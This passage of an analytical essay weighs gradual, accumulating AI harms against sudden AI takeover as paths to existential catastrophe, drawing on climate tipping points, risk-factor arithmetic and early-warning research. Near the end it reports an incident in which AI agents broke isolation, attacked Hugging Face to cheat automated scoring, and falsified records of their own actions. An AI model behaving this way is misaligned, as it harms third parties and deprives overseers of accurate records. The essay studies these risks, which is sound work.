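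There is no agreement on how small the chance of recovery must be for a catastrophe to count as existential. Ord's definition allows for a remote chance, so a regime with a one-in-a-million chance of falling before humanity died out would surely qualify. A collapse with a 50 percent chance of recovery is harder to classify. It seems most accurate to call it a catastrophe that may turn out to be existential, and to count the uncertainty as part of the risk.

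### Misery without extinction

Cappelen and colleagues' definition of humanity's destruction covers extinction, near-extinction and lost autonomy. Vredenburgh objects that it leaves out wellbeing. AI systems might compete with people for resources until the average human life was bad enough to make the situation as terrible as extinction. She would count this as an existential threat too.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition of "existential risk" omits lasting misery. They think the term's meaning should be chosen for its usefulness rather than discovered as a fact, so they are happy to consider a broader definition. But they suspect that including lasting misery would not change their estimates much.

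They imagine three futures, in which people and AI coexist peacefully, people control AI, or AI controls people. Coexistence seems unlikely to make people miserable for long. Human control could cause lasting misery only if it used up vast resources. Under AI control, they think the AI systems would have to intend lasting misery, since competition for resources alone would more likely end in extinction.

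This argument overlooks unintended suffering. People have driven many animals into small, poor habitats without intending them to suffer, and without wiping them out, because the remaining land wasn't worth taking. AI systems could treat people the same way. The three futures also omit the case that matters most for the accumulative hypothesis, in which society collapses and nobody controls very much. The survivors would then suffer from hunger and disease, even if no AI intended it or was still running.

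Vredenburgh's proposal is sound if the misery is permanent, and Ord's definition already covers that case, since people trapped in wretched lives have lost most of their potential. But the proposal shouldn't relax the requirement of permanence. Most people in history lived close to subsistence, and many of their descendants now live far better. Three centuries of low wellbeing would be horrific on an enormous scale, but they wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if conditions then improved.

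### The weaker claim

Kasirzadeh can fall back on the weaker version of her hypothesis, which she calls "accumulative AI catastrophic risk". In this version, the harms still lead to a global catastrophe, but it need not be permanent.

The claim is much easier to defend if it doesn't require the damage to be permanent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that accumulating AI harms cause a global collapse, and a 5 percent chance that people never recover if it happens. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then only 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who agrees with Belfield that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely should expect a gap of this kind between the chance of collapse and the chance of existential catastrophe. Past collapses can also then serve as partial examples instead of counterexamples.

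Governments still have plenty of reason to act if only the weaker claim is true. A collapse that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, and rebuilding industry centuries later would not undo those deaths. Kasirzadeh's case for studying how harms combine, instead of assigning each to a separate group of experts, also still holds, because it depends on the harms interacting and not on the damage being permanent.

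The weaker claim can't justify giving these harms the special priority that some philosophers give to existential risks. That priority rests on the value of future generations who would never exist or never flourish. If people recover, most of that future remains. The difference between the two claims may matter little to someone who cares mainly about people alive now, but it could determine which problem a longtermist, who gives great weight to the distant future, chooses to work on.

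## What climate change shows about gradual catastrophe

Nobody has seen AI harms accumulate into a global disaster, so Kasirzadeh compares them to climate change. One car journey makes almost no difference to the climate, but greenhouse gas emissions are dangerous because so many of them add up, possibly to irreversible changes. She thinks AI harms could add up in a similar way.

She also quotes Ord's contrast between climate change and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons came from an unpredictable scientific breakthrough, are controlled by a few powerful actors, and pose "a small risk of sudden and precipitous catastrophe". Climate change comes from centuries of expanding old technologies and from the choices of everyone in the world. Ord considers some level of climate catastrophe certain and says the main uncertainty is how bad it will be.

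AI has features of both. A few companies build the most capable systems, but huge numbers of people and organisations decide how to use them. But nobody can say that some level of catastrophe from AI is certain. A tonne of carbon dioxide always adds to warming, whereas an AI system may make a hospital more or less resilient.

### From gradual warming to global catastrophe

Climate researchers' argument has a physical part and a social part. The physical part concerns tipping elements. These are large parts of the Earth system, such as ice sheets and rainforests, that can shift into a different state once warming passes a threshold. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster.

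*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which about 2 °C of warming triggers the irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Returning to today's temperature would not restore the ice sheet to its present state. This is the same hysteresis as in the toy model of society, but in a model of a real ice sheet.

One tipping element can also push another towards its threshold. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases methane and carbon dioxide, which cause further warming. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 160 authors, concludes that most such interactions are destabilising.

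The social part explains how a hotter planet could lead to a global catastrophe, which Kemp and colleagues define as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They give four reasons for concern:

- Climate change played a part in the collapse of many earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
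- It could strain many systems until they fail together, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.
- It could prevent people from recovering from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war.

The third reason closely resembles Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Damage can also grow faster than warming. In the four largest maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10 percent of production rises from 7 percent at 2 °C of warming to 86 percent at 4 °C.

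The harm from a given amount of warming also depends on the society it affects. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, argue that people could manage 3 °C of warming in an equal, cooperative world with trusted institutions, but that the same warming could be catastrophic in a divided world that was mass-producing autonomous weapons. They also warn of "global systems death spirals", a phrase from Beard's earlier work, in which environmental and social damage reinforce each other. For instance, failed harvests might lead to war, which might ruin more farmland.

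### Thresholds the climate may have crossed

In October 2025, Lenton and colleagues reported that warm-water coral reefs were already crossing their tipping point, with the world about 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2 °C for that threshold, so the reefs had probably passed it some years earlier. Even if warming never exceeded 1.5 °C, all these reefs would be virtually certain to pass a point of no return, according to Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025).

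Lenton and colleagues also think that less than 2 °C of warming could cause the collapse of the Atlantic currents that keep north-west Europe mild. Together with deforestation, the same warming could kill much of the Amazon rainforest.

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey said that the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets may have crossed their tipping points, according to the Xinhua news story *报告：极地部分冰盖或已越过气候临界点* (Zhang, 2026). Losing both completely would raise sea levels by about 12 metres over hundreds or thousands of years. The subpolar gyre, a circulating current in the North Atlantic, may also have crossed its tipping point. The same month, *Earth's Ice Has Crossed an Alarming Threshold* (Lapointe, 2026) covered a study in *Science* with similarly grim findings about the planet's frozen regions as a whole.

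These findings support Kasirzadeh's basic idea, because billions of minor contributions seem able to push a large system past a threshold. But the climate has many thresholds, and crossing one doesn't make everything collapse. The death of the reefs threatens the livelihoods of hundreds of millions of people, yet the world economy continues to function. AI might similarly ruin one institution, such as a country's newspapers, and leave others working.

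Coral reefs are perhaps the closest natural parallel to the accumulative pathway. Overfishing and nutrient pollution weaken them, and then a heatwave kills them. Lenton and colleagues recommend reducing these local pressures to make reefs more resilient, although they think only bringing warming back below 1.5 °C, towards 1 °C, would prevent their permanent loss.

### How far AI harms resemble emissions

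Many people contribute to AI harms, as they do to emissions. No single motorist causes climate change, and no single company that replaces its junior staff with AI causes a collapse in trust or employment. If any one of them stopped, very little would change. The comparison is weaker for the companies that develop AI, because the leading ones are few enough for a government to regulate individually.

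The benefits of using AI often come before the harms, as they do when people burn coal. A bank saves money this year by automating its loan decisions, while any loss of resilience appears later and affects other people too. But many AI harms are immediate. Someone wrongly refused a loan by the software suffers at once and may complain or sue, which could make AI harms easier to fight than emissions. The damage to society as a whole comes later, and nobody in particular has a reason to sue over it.

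The sources of harm are harder to compare. Officials can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, but they can't trace a particular flood to that power station. With AI, a particular harm is often easier to trace than its contribution to the total. Investigators may be able to show that a hospital's software missed a particular patient's sepsis, but nobody knows how much that error weakened society. Some individual AI harms are also hard to trace, as the dispute over young people's jobs shows.

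Whether harms accumulate depends most on how long they last. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries, so steady emissions keep raising the level. Methane breaks down in roughly a decade, so steady methane emissions eventually produce a steady level. Damage to society that occurs at a steady rate would level off in the same way if people repaired a fixed share of it each year.

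Many AI harms probably fade fairly quickly, as methane does in the atmosphere. People who lose their jobs often find others, and most false stories are soon forgotten. Other harms last much longer. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and a profession that stops training beginners may need a generation to recover its skills. The case for accumulative catastrophe depends on how much of the harm lasts, which nobody has measured.

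A remedy can also hide an accumulating danger. Some researchers have considered cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would arrive abruptly. Kemp and colleagues say this remedy could therefore improve the typical outcome while making the worst one worse. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI to cope with a shortage of doctors might treat patients well until the AI fails.

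### Nothing like atmospheric concentration

Climate scientists can measure the quantity that accumulates. Carbon dioxide from a car in Brazil is the same substance as carbon dioxide from a power station in Poland, so they can add the two together. They can then use the total concentration to estimate the eventual warming:

long-run warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

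Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If the concentration settled at one and a half times its pre-industrial level, the best estimate of the warming would be about 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.3 °C.

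In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause only about 1.2 °C of warming without feedbacks, such as changes in water vapour and clouds. These feedbacks are so hard to estimate that the likely range for total warming stayed at about 1.5 to 4.5 °C for forty years.

There is no such quantity for AI. A biased loan decision, a fake video and a stolen password are different kinds of harm with no common unit. The number of recorded AI incidents is inadequate because it counts trivial and disastrous errors equally. The computing power that AI uses is measurable, but the same amount could be used to find new medicines or to write propaganda.

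Surveys of public trust, or records of how quickly cities recover from blackouts, would come closer to measuring resilience. But these are more like measurements of temperature than of greenhouse gas concentration, because they describe society's condition without showing how much AI contributed to it. Trust, for example, can also fall because of a war or a corrupt government.

Kasirzadeh recognises part of this problem and suggests that setting a critical threshold for AI's social risks would require risk assessment, historical trends, expert consensus and regular updating. Such a threshold would help people decide when to act. But it would be partly a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, whereas an ice sheet's threshold does not depend on expert agreement.

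Lenton and colleagues can say that the world must halve its emissions from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050 to limit the time spent above 1.5 °C. Nobody can give a comparable limit for AI harms. These harms could still be accumulating, as carbon dioxide did long before anyone measured it, but the success of climate science in predicting warming lends little support to predictions about AI.

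The social part of the climate argument is a fairer comparison. Researchers have no simple formula for predicting whether governments will collapse either, even when they can estimate how hot the planet will get. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that these risks are difficult to quantify, even in models. The accumulative hypothesis resembles this more speculative part of climate research, but it has no well-measured physical science to support it.

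### Is climate change an existential risk?

Many researchers doubt that climate change could by itself cause an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He now thinks the risk is lower because emissions are heading somewhere between the lower two of the IPCC's four original pathways, and because estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed, making extreme warming less likely.

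Kemp and colleagues are more worried about the extremes. They cite an 18 percent chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5 °C, and point out that feedbacks could raise greenhouse gas levels even after people cut their emissions. They also note that emissions up to 2022 had matched the worst pathway most closely, though they accept that cheaper renewable energy might change this. They mainly object that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases, so it is premature to be confident that climate change couldn't cause extinction.

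*Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) notes that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has also criticised *The Precipice* for being too dismissive of climate change. Even so, the evidence for a global catastrophe is much stronger than the evidence for a permanent one. Losing a tenth of the maize harvest in the main growing regions could cause famines without threatening humanity's survival. The damage would also be uneven. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* (2025) describes small island states as facing complete uninhabitability, while developed regions face mainly economic and infrastructure problems. Those regions could probably preserve much of what humanity needs to recover.

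Beard and Kemp think the question is misguided. Because climate change will interact with many other dangers, they would ask how much it adds to the overall risk of extinction or the collapse of industrial society. They also consider "existential risk" too vague, because it depends on contested ideas about humanity's potential. They are right that a danger can matter without being sufficient on its own. But their approach answers a different question, and determining whether the damage would be permanent still requires an argument about recovery.

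Climate change is probably the best-documented gradual danger. It has a measurable cause and thresholds that the world may already have crossed, yet experts still disagree about whether it could be existential. It therefore supports Kasirzadeh's weaker claim, that accumulating harms could cause a global catastrophe, much better than her claim that they could cause an existential one.

Climate change could also prolong a collapse in one way that AI harms could not. If civilisation collapsed, most AI systems would stop working when the electricity failed, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and the survivors would have to farm in a hotter world for centuries.

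AI could still be worse than climate change because it could also weaken the response to the harm it causes, by generating propaganda or replacing the officials responsible for dealing with that harm. Kemp and colleagues say that misinformation has already hindered action on the climate, and AI could produce far more of it. If AI badly damaged people's ability to recognise problems and agree on solutions, the relatively hopeful record of adapting to physical dangers would be a poor guide to how well they would adapt to AI.

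## How the two pathways affect each other and which is likelier

Public health researchers can estimate how much less illness there would be if nobody smoked, even though smoking isn't itself a disease. Ord applied the same method to humanity's survival. On this approach, AI harms that could never cause an existential catastrophe by themselves still matter if they make one from another cause more likely.

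### Existential risk factors

Ord defines an existential risk factor as anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or leaves people less able to respond to one. His main example is the threat of war between great powers. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that eliminating this threat for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total at one in six, so the threat of war accounts for a risk of about one in 60, far more than asteroids.

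Risk factors overlap, so their contributions can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe would happen only if governments were at war and voters distrusted all experts. Either ending the war or restoring trust would prevent it, so each factor accounts for the whole risk.

Ord is less worried about two unrelated disasters striking together, because if each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. A risk factor matters most when it increases a risk that is already large, and Ord counts AI among the largest. He also warns that people could use the idea of risk factors to justify whatever they already wanted to work on.

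In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen traced how existing or near-term AI might increase other existential risks.

| Existential risk | How AI could raise it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | An AI arms race between nuclear states makes a first strike more likely |
| Pandemics | Online falsehoods lead people to refuse quarantine or vaccines, or AI helps somebody design a pathogen |
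| Climate change | Misinformation keeps voters and politicians from agreeing on a response |
| Misaligned AI | Companies or states in a race neglect safety |
| Permanent dictatorship | AI surveillance helps a repressive government stay in power |

Polarised politicians may be unable to pass laws against any of these dangers, and an arms race may use up the money and attention that governments need to deal with the others.

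Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew these connections as a diagram. Tension between states affects five of the diagram's six sources of risk, while surveillance affects only one, so they tentatively suggest that researchers prioritize relations between states. They admit that such comparisons are speculative, since the connections may differ greatly in strength. They say little about AI's benefits, so they don't show that AI raises existential risk overall.

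These routes only require AI harms to leave people somewhat worse at handling another danger, not to make society collapse. This weaker claim is much easier to believe than the full accumulative hypothesis.

### How each pathway feeds the other

Suppose a company's tests show that its newest AI system has been deceiving its testers. In a healthy society, an employee can report this to a regulator with enough experts to check the evidence. The public believes the regulator, and the government orders the company to stop.

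Years of smaller AI harms could weaken every step. The regulator may have stopped training its own experts because it relies on AI advice. The company may dismiss genuine evidence as a deepfake, an advantage often called the "liar's dividend" (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen). A government that fears a foreign rival may let the company carry on anyway.

This kind of erosion could weaken three of the four ways to survive that Cappelen and colleagues describe. A ban depends on governments that can cooperate, alignment on companies that take their time, and oversight on people who can detect and disable dangerous systems. Only the fourth, scientific barriers, would be unaffected. Some AI harms matter much less here than others. Biased loan decisions, for example, probably have little effect on oversight, while a regulator's loss of expertise affects it directly. Severe erosion might even delay powerful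 AI, because chip factories and data centres need reliable electricity and trade.

Conversely, a near-miss with powerful AI can weaken institutions. Developers might stop a dangerous system only after it had spread through the computers of banks and hospitals, so removing it would interrupt their services. People could lose trust in the officials who had called it safe, and rival governments could blame one another.

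Even a sensible response to an AI incident might backfire. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) imagines a frightening incident that persuades governments to restrict AI research. Funding dries up, but somebody eventually builds a powerful AI anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. By then, the methods for controlling it are out of date. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents arguably slowed the development of safer reactors and left the world using older ones.

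A near-miss could equally make governments better prepared. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, California sued OpenAI, which looks more like an attempt to strengthen oversight than a sign that it is weakening. The dangerous case is a loop in which each near-miss weakens oversight, making the next one more likely.

### Is there time for slow erosion?

Kasirzadeh sets her scenario of interacting harms in 2040. If somebody builds a superintelligence in 2030, the slow erosion she describes may never finish. A hostile superintelligence could cause a decisive catastrophe first, and a helpful one might repair the damage.

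AI is progressing fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it completes half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 110 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025.

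Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. At the current rate, they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in under two years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, or how a model that could do a year of programming would compare with a superintelligence.

The trend seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

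However, equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete aren't always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's models are well past 30 minutes, so this mainly affects comparisons with older models.

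Models also do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The judgment needed to design such tests may be important for inventing better AI.

Progress would speed up further if AI took over AI research. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's own research probably accounts for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)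 says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress and said people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But the next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if he meant that AI now helps people build its successors, rather than building them alone.

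To see how much timing matters, suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence. Erosion that takes 15 years then has about a 4 percent chance of finishing first. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, erosion's chance of finishing first rises to 46 percent.

One reply is that AI could speed up the erosion too. Attackers can adopt new AI agents within weeks, while courts and elections still take months or years. If erosion took 5 years instead of 15, it would have about a 33 percent chance of finishing first in the 20 percent case.

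But faster AI progress would probably also bring superintelligence closer. If it made erosion and the arrival of superintelligence both happen twice as fast, the odds of which came first would stay the same. The reply works only if AI speeds up erosion more, and nobody has shown that it does.

The timing objection is much weaker against erosion as a risk factor, because erosion can add to the risk by leaving institutions in worse condition when superintelligence arrives, even if they haven't collapsed.

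### An example with invented figures

We can compare the two pathways by estimating the chance that each leads to existential catastrophe over the same period. Suppose that on the accumulative pathway, AI harms have a 30 percent chance of pushing society to a dangerous threshold. A shock then has a 50 percent chance of making society collapse, and if it does, there is a 5 percent chance that people never recover.

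accumulative risk = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0075

On the decisive pathway, there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a 20 percent chance that it is misaligned, and a 30 percent chance that it then overpowers humanity.

decisive risk = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03

With these figures, the decisive catastrophe is four times as likely as the accumulative one. But suppose a society at its threshold is so bad at overseeing AI that the chance of misalignment doubles to 40 percent. The decisive risk in that society is 0.06, up from 0.03. Society has a 30 percent chance of reaching this condition.

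indirect contribution of erosion = 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009

Erosion therefore adds more risk by making a takeover more likely (0.9 percent) than by causing a permanent collapse (0.75 percent). This is mainly because people usually recover from a collapse, whereas a hostile superintelligence could prevent recovery.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Accumulative risk | Decisive risk without erosion | Indirect contribution |
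|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.75% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 1% chance of never recovering | 0.15% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 20% chance of never recovering | 3% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 5% chance of misalignment | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.23% |
| 90% chance of superintelligence | 0.75% | 5.4% | 1.62% |
| Erosion raises misalignment by a quarter | 0.75% | 3% | 0.23% |

Halving any factor in a product halves the result, so the most important inputs are the ones people are least sure about. For the accumulative risk, that is probably the chance that society never recovers. Even if society were certain to reach its threshold, the accumulative risk would be only 2.5 percent. For the indirect contribution, the most important input is how much erosion raises the chance of misalignment. The increase must be at least 83 percent for the indirect contribution to match the direct one.

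Less severe erosion could matter just as much if it were more likely. If it had a 60 percent chance of happening and raised the chance of misalignment by half, its indirect contribution would also be 0.9 percent, even if society never came near a threshold.

A collapse might also prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, a possibility the calculation leaves out. In the original example, half of the weakened societies collapse. If they all collapsed before anyone built a superintelligence, and nobody ever built one afterwards, the risk removed in that half would exactly cancel the risk that erosion added in the other half. But people who recovered could try again, so a collapse might only postpone the danger.

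### Safeguards that fail together

Cappelen and colleagues estimate a 6.25 percent chance of humanity's destruction by assuming that each of the four ways to survive has an even chance of working. They use what safety engineers call a Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only if something passes through a hole in every slice.

Grossi accepts their formula, which already takes each chance on the assumption that the previous safeguards have failed. He objects to using even chances. People would probably rely on AI to oversee powerful AI, and that works only if the AI they rely on is aligned. Suppose half of the possible methods of oversight are of this kind. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25 percent chance of working, and the chance of destruction becomes

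0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4 percent

If a third of the methods need aligned AI, a third need a successful ban, and a third need neither, the result is 10.4 percent, two-thirds higher than the original estimate. The calculation assumes that people who know nothing about several possibilities should consider them equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial. His broader point doesn't depend on this principle, because several safeguards could fail for the same reason, such as the erosion of the institutions behind them.

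Grossi also stresses possibilities that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown way to survive, with an even chance of working, halves the original estimate to 3.1 percent, and adding four reduces it to 0.4 percent. Since nobody can know how many such ways there are, he doubts that any specific figure or range for the overall risk has a sensible basis.

Dung is more hopeful about estimating the risk. An estimate based on a list of ways to survive will probably be too high, because the list will leave some out, while one based on a list of ways to be destroyed will be too low for the same reason. He suggests using the first as an upper bound on the risk and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check is useful, but the bounds are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them, and two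 bad estimates can easily pass it.

### What experts expect

Surveys of experts don't settle which pathway is likelier. The most relevant one, from August 2020, went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was to have happened in each of several ways.

The five named scenarios were a takeover by a single superintelligence, Christiano's two failure scenarios (one slow and one sudden), a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. The median estimates for these were all between 10 and 12.5 percent. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent. Respondents disagreed strongly, and for every scenario at least one gave a probability of 70 percent or more. They typically rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

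About 69 percent of respondents had become less worried about the single-superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field, at least relative to other scenarios. But the median respondent still gave a total of 50 percent to that scenario and Christiano's two, all of which involve misaligned AI gaining power.

The researchers surveyed could not choose Kasirzadeh's hypothesis because she published it more than three years after the survey. Christiano's slow failure and the war scenario each share something with it, and some respondents who chose "other" may have had a similar idea in mind. The survey is old, and many of those invited worked for organisations that study dangers from powerful AI, which may have influenced their answers.

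AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group of machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from human-level AI was 5 to 10 percent. That estimate covers only extinction and doesn't separate a sudden takeover from a gradual collapse.

### Testing the claim of equal plausibility

Kasirzadeh sees "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative pathway less plausible than the decisive one. She also says accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically, so the comparison must rely partly on judgment.

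The number of steps in each story doesn't settle which pathway is likelier. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, suspected that people find disasters with several causes more believable because the details are vivid, even though every added detail makes a story less likely. Ord replied that it is too easy to accuse opponents of a bias. The point about added detail applies to an accumulative story in which five harms combine, but also to a decisive one in which a superintelligence must escape, gain resources and defeat humanity.

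One reason the accumulative pathway might be likelier is that it doesn't depend on anybody building a superintelligence. Many of the harms it begins with already exist. If the chance of superintelligence in the example were 10 percent instead of 50, the decisive risk would fall to 0.6 percent, slightly below the accumulative risk.

The accumulative pathway is less likely than the decisive one to cause a permanent collapse, because it leaves no hostile superintelligence behind to prevent a recovery. This difference is inherent to the two pathways, and it is a reason to think the accumulative one is less likely to end in an existential catastrophe.

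Her claim is much stronger for catastrophes that people could recover from. In the original example, the chance of an accumulative collapse, permanent or not, is 15 percent, five times the chance of a takeover. If superintelligence is reasonably likely this century, the decisive pathway seems the more likely route to an existential catastrophe. In that case, AI's gradual harms may add most to that risk by weakening the people and institutions that would have to prevent a takeover.

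## Warning signs before a threshold

The decisive pathway, a sudden takeover, may give clearer warnings than a slow build-up of harm, even though the slow build-up should leave more time for them. An AI system can do something alarming long before it can do anything catastrophic, whereas a weakening society may look much the same from one year to the next.

### Warnings of a takeover

The warning signs of a takeover would be AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The most persuasive warning would be a near-miss, in which a system acted on such an aim but did limited harm.

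In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could cheat it.

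The goal of passing a test was enough to lead the agents to do this, even without a goal of gaining power over people. This fits the idea that a harmless-sounding goal can give an AI reasons to do harm.

Within weeks of the attack, a coalition of 15 US states demanded more openness from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). California sued in November. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same challenge, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

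The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". If that count is right, most of the others drew far less attention, so governments may act only on spectacular near-misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether training had encouraged the behaviour in such incidents and whether the agents would have gone further. Without those answers, a developer might fix one security hole but not the cause of the behaviour.

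These warnings may also become less reliable as AI improves. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had falsified them on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is one person's opinion, but a more capable system with the wrong aims would have good reason to avoid giving another warning.

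### Why a weakening system raises no alarm

Vredenburgh uses banks to explain why the accumulative pathway may produce no comparable event. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from other banks, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. The system absorbed shocks until reserves were too low, then failed in the financial crisis.

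Suppose ten banks each hold $10 billion in cash, and customers of one bank withdraw $12 billion. The bank borrows $2 billion from the others and pays everyone. Years later, each bank holds $3 billion, and another $12 billion withdrawal forces the bank to borrow $9 billion. The others have $27 billion between them, so everyone still gets paid. Once each bank holds only $1 billion, the ten together can't cover a withdrawal of that size.

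Customers would have noticed no difference between the first two episodes. Reformers would have had no failure to point to, even though the banks had lost 70 percent of their reserves. Vredenburgh therefore thinks accidents are less likely, for some accumulative risks than for decisive ones, to prompt a ban in time.

Hospitals could weaken in the same way if they relied on AI and trained fewer staff to work without it. When one hospital's system failed, its neighbours could take the patients, so managers might conclude that the arrangement was safe. But the neighbours could not help in this way if a fault disabled every hospital's system on the same day.

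### Critical slowing down

A system's hidden weakness may still be detectable from how it recovers. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that systems as different as lakes and the climate recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. Researchers call this critical slowing down. The feedbacks that return a system to its healthy state weaken near a threshold, and at the threshold they no longer return it. The toy model of society also slows in this way, with its recovery rate falling as harms build up.

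The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Where this is impractical, researchers study its ordinary fluctuations. As recovery slows, each month's measurement becomes more strongly correlated with the previous month's, a pattern called rising autocorrelation. New shocks also arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so the system fluctuates more widely and its variance rises.

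Suppose random events push a hospital's waiting list above or below its normal length each month, and a share *a* of any deviation remains a month later. The autocorrelation is then *a*, and

variance of the waiting list = variance of the monthly shocks / (1 − *a*²)

If the hospital corrects half of any deviation each month, *a* is 0.5 and the list's variance is 1.33 times that of the shocks. If it loses staff and corrects only a tenth, *a* is 0.9 and the list's variance is 5.26 times that of the shocks, roughly four times what it was, even though the shocks are no bigger.

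This method is attractive for studying AI because researchers don't have to add up different kinds of harm. They could notice that the hospital was recovering more slowly before they knew whether automation, cyberattacks or something else was responsible. They would then need other evidence to establish the cause.

Researchers can't use the signals to predict when a collapse will happen. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a shock will often tip a system well before it reaches the threshold. The same signals can also precede milder changes that are easy to reverse.

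### Successes, false alarms and missed collapses

Experiments have confirmed critical slowing down in lasers and nerve cells, and researchers found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web's shift was complete.

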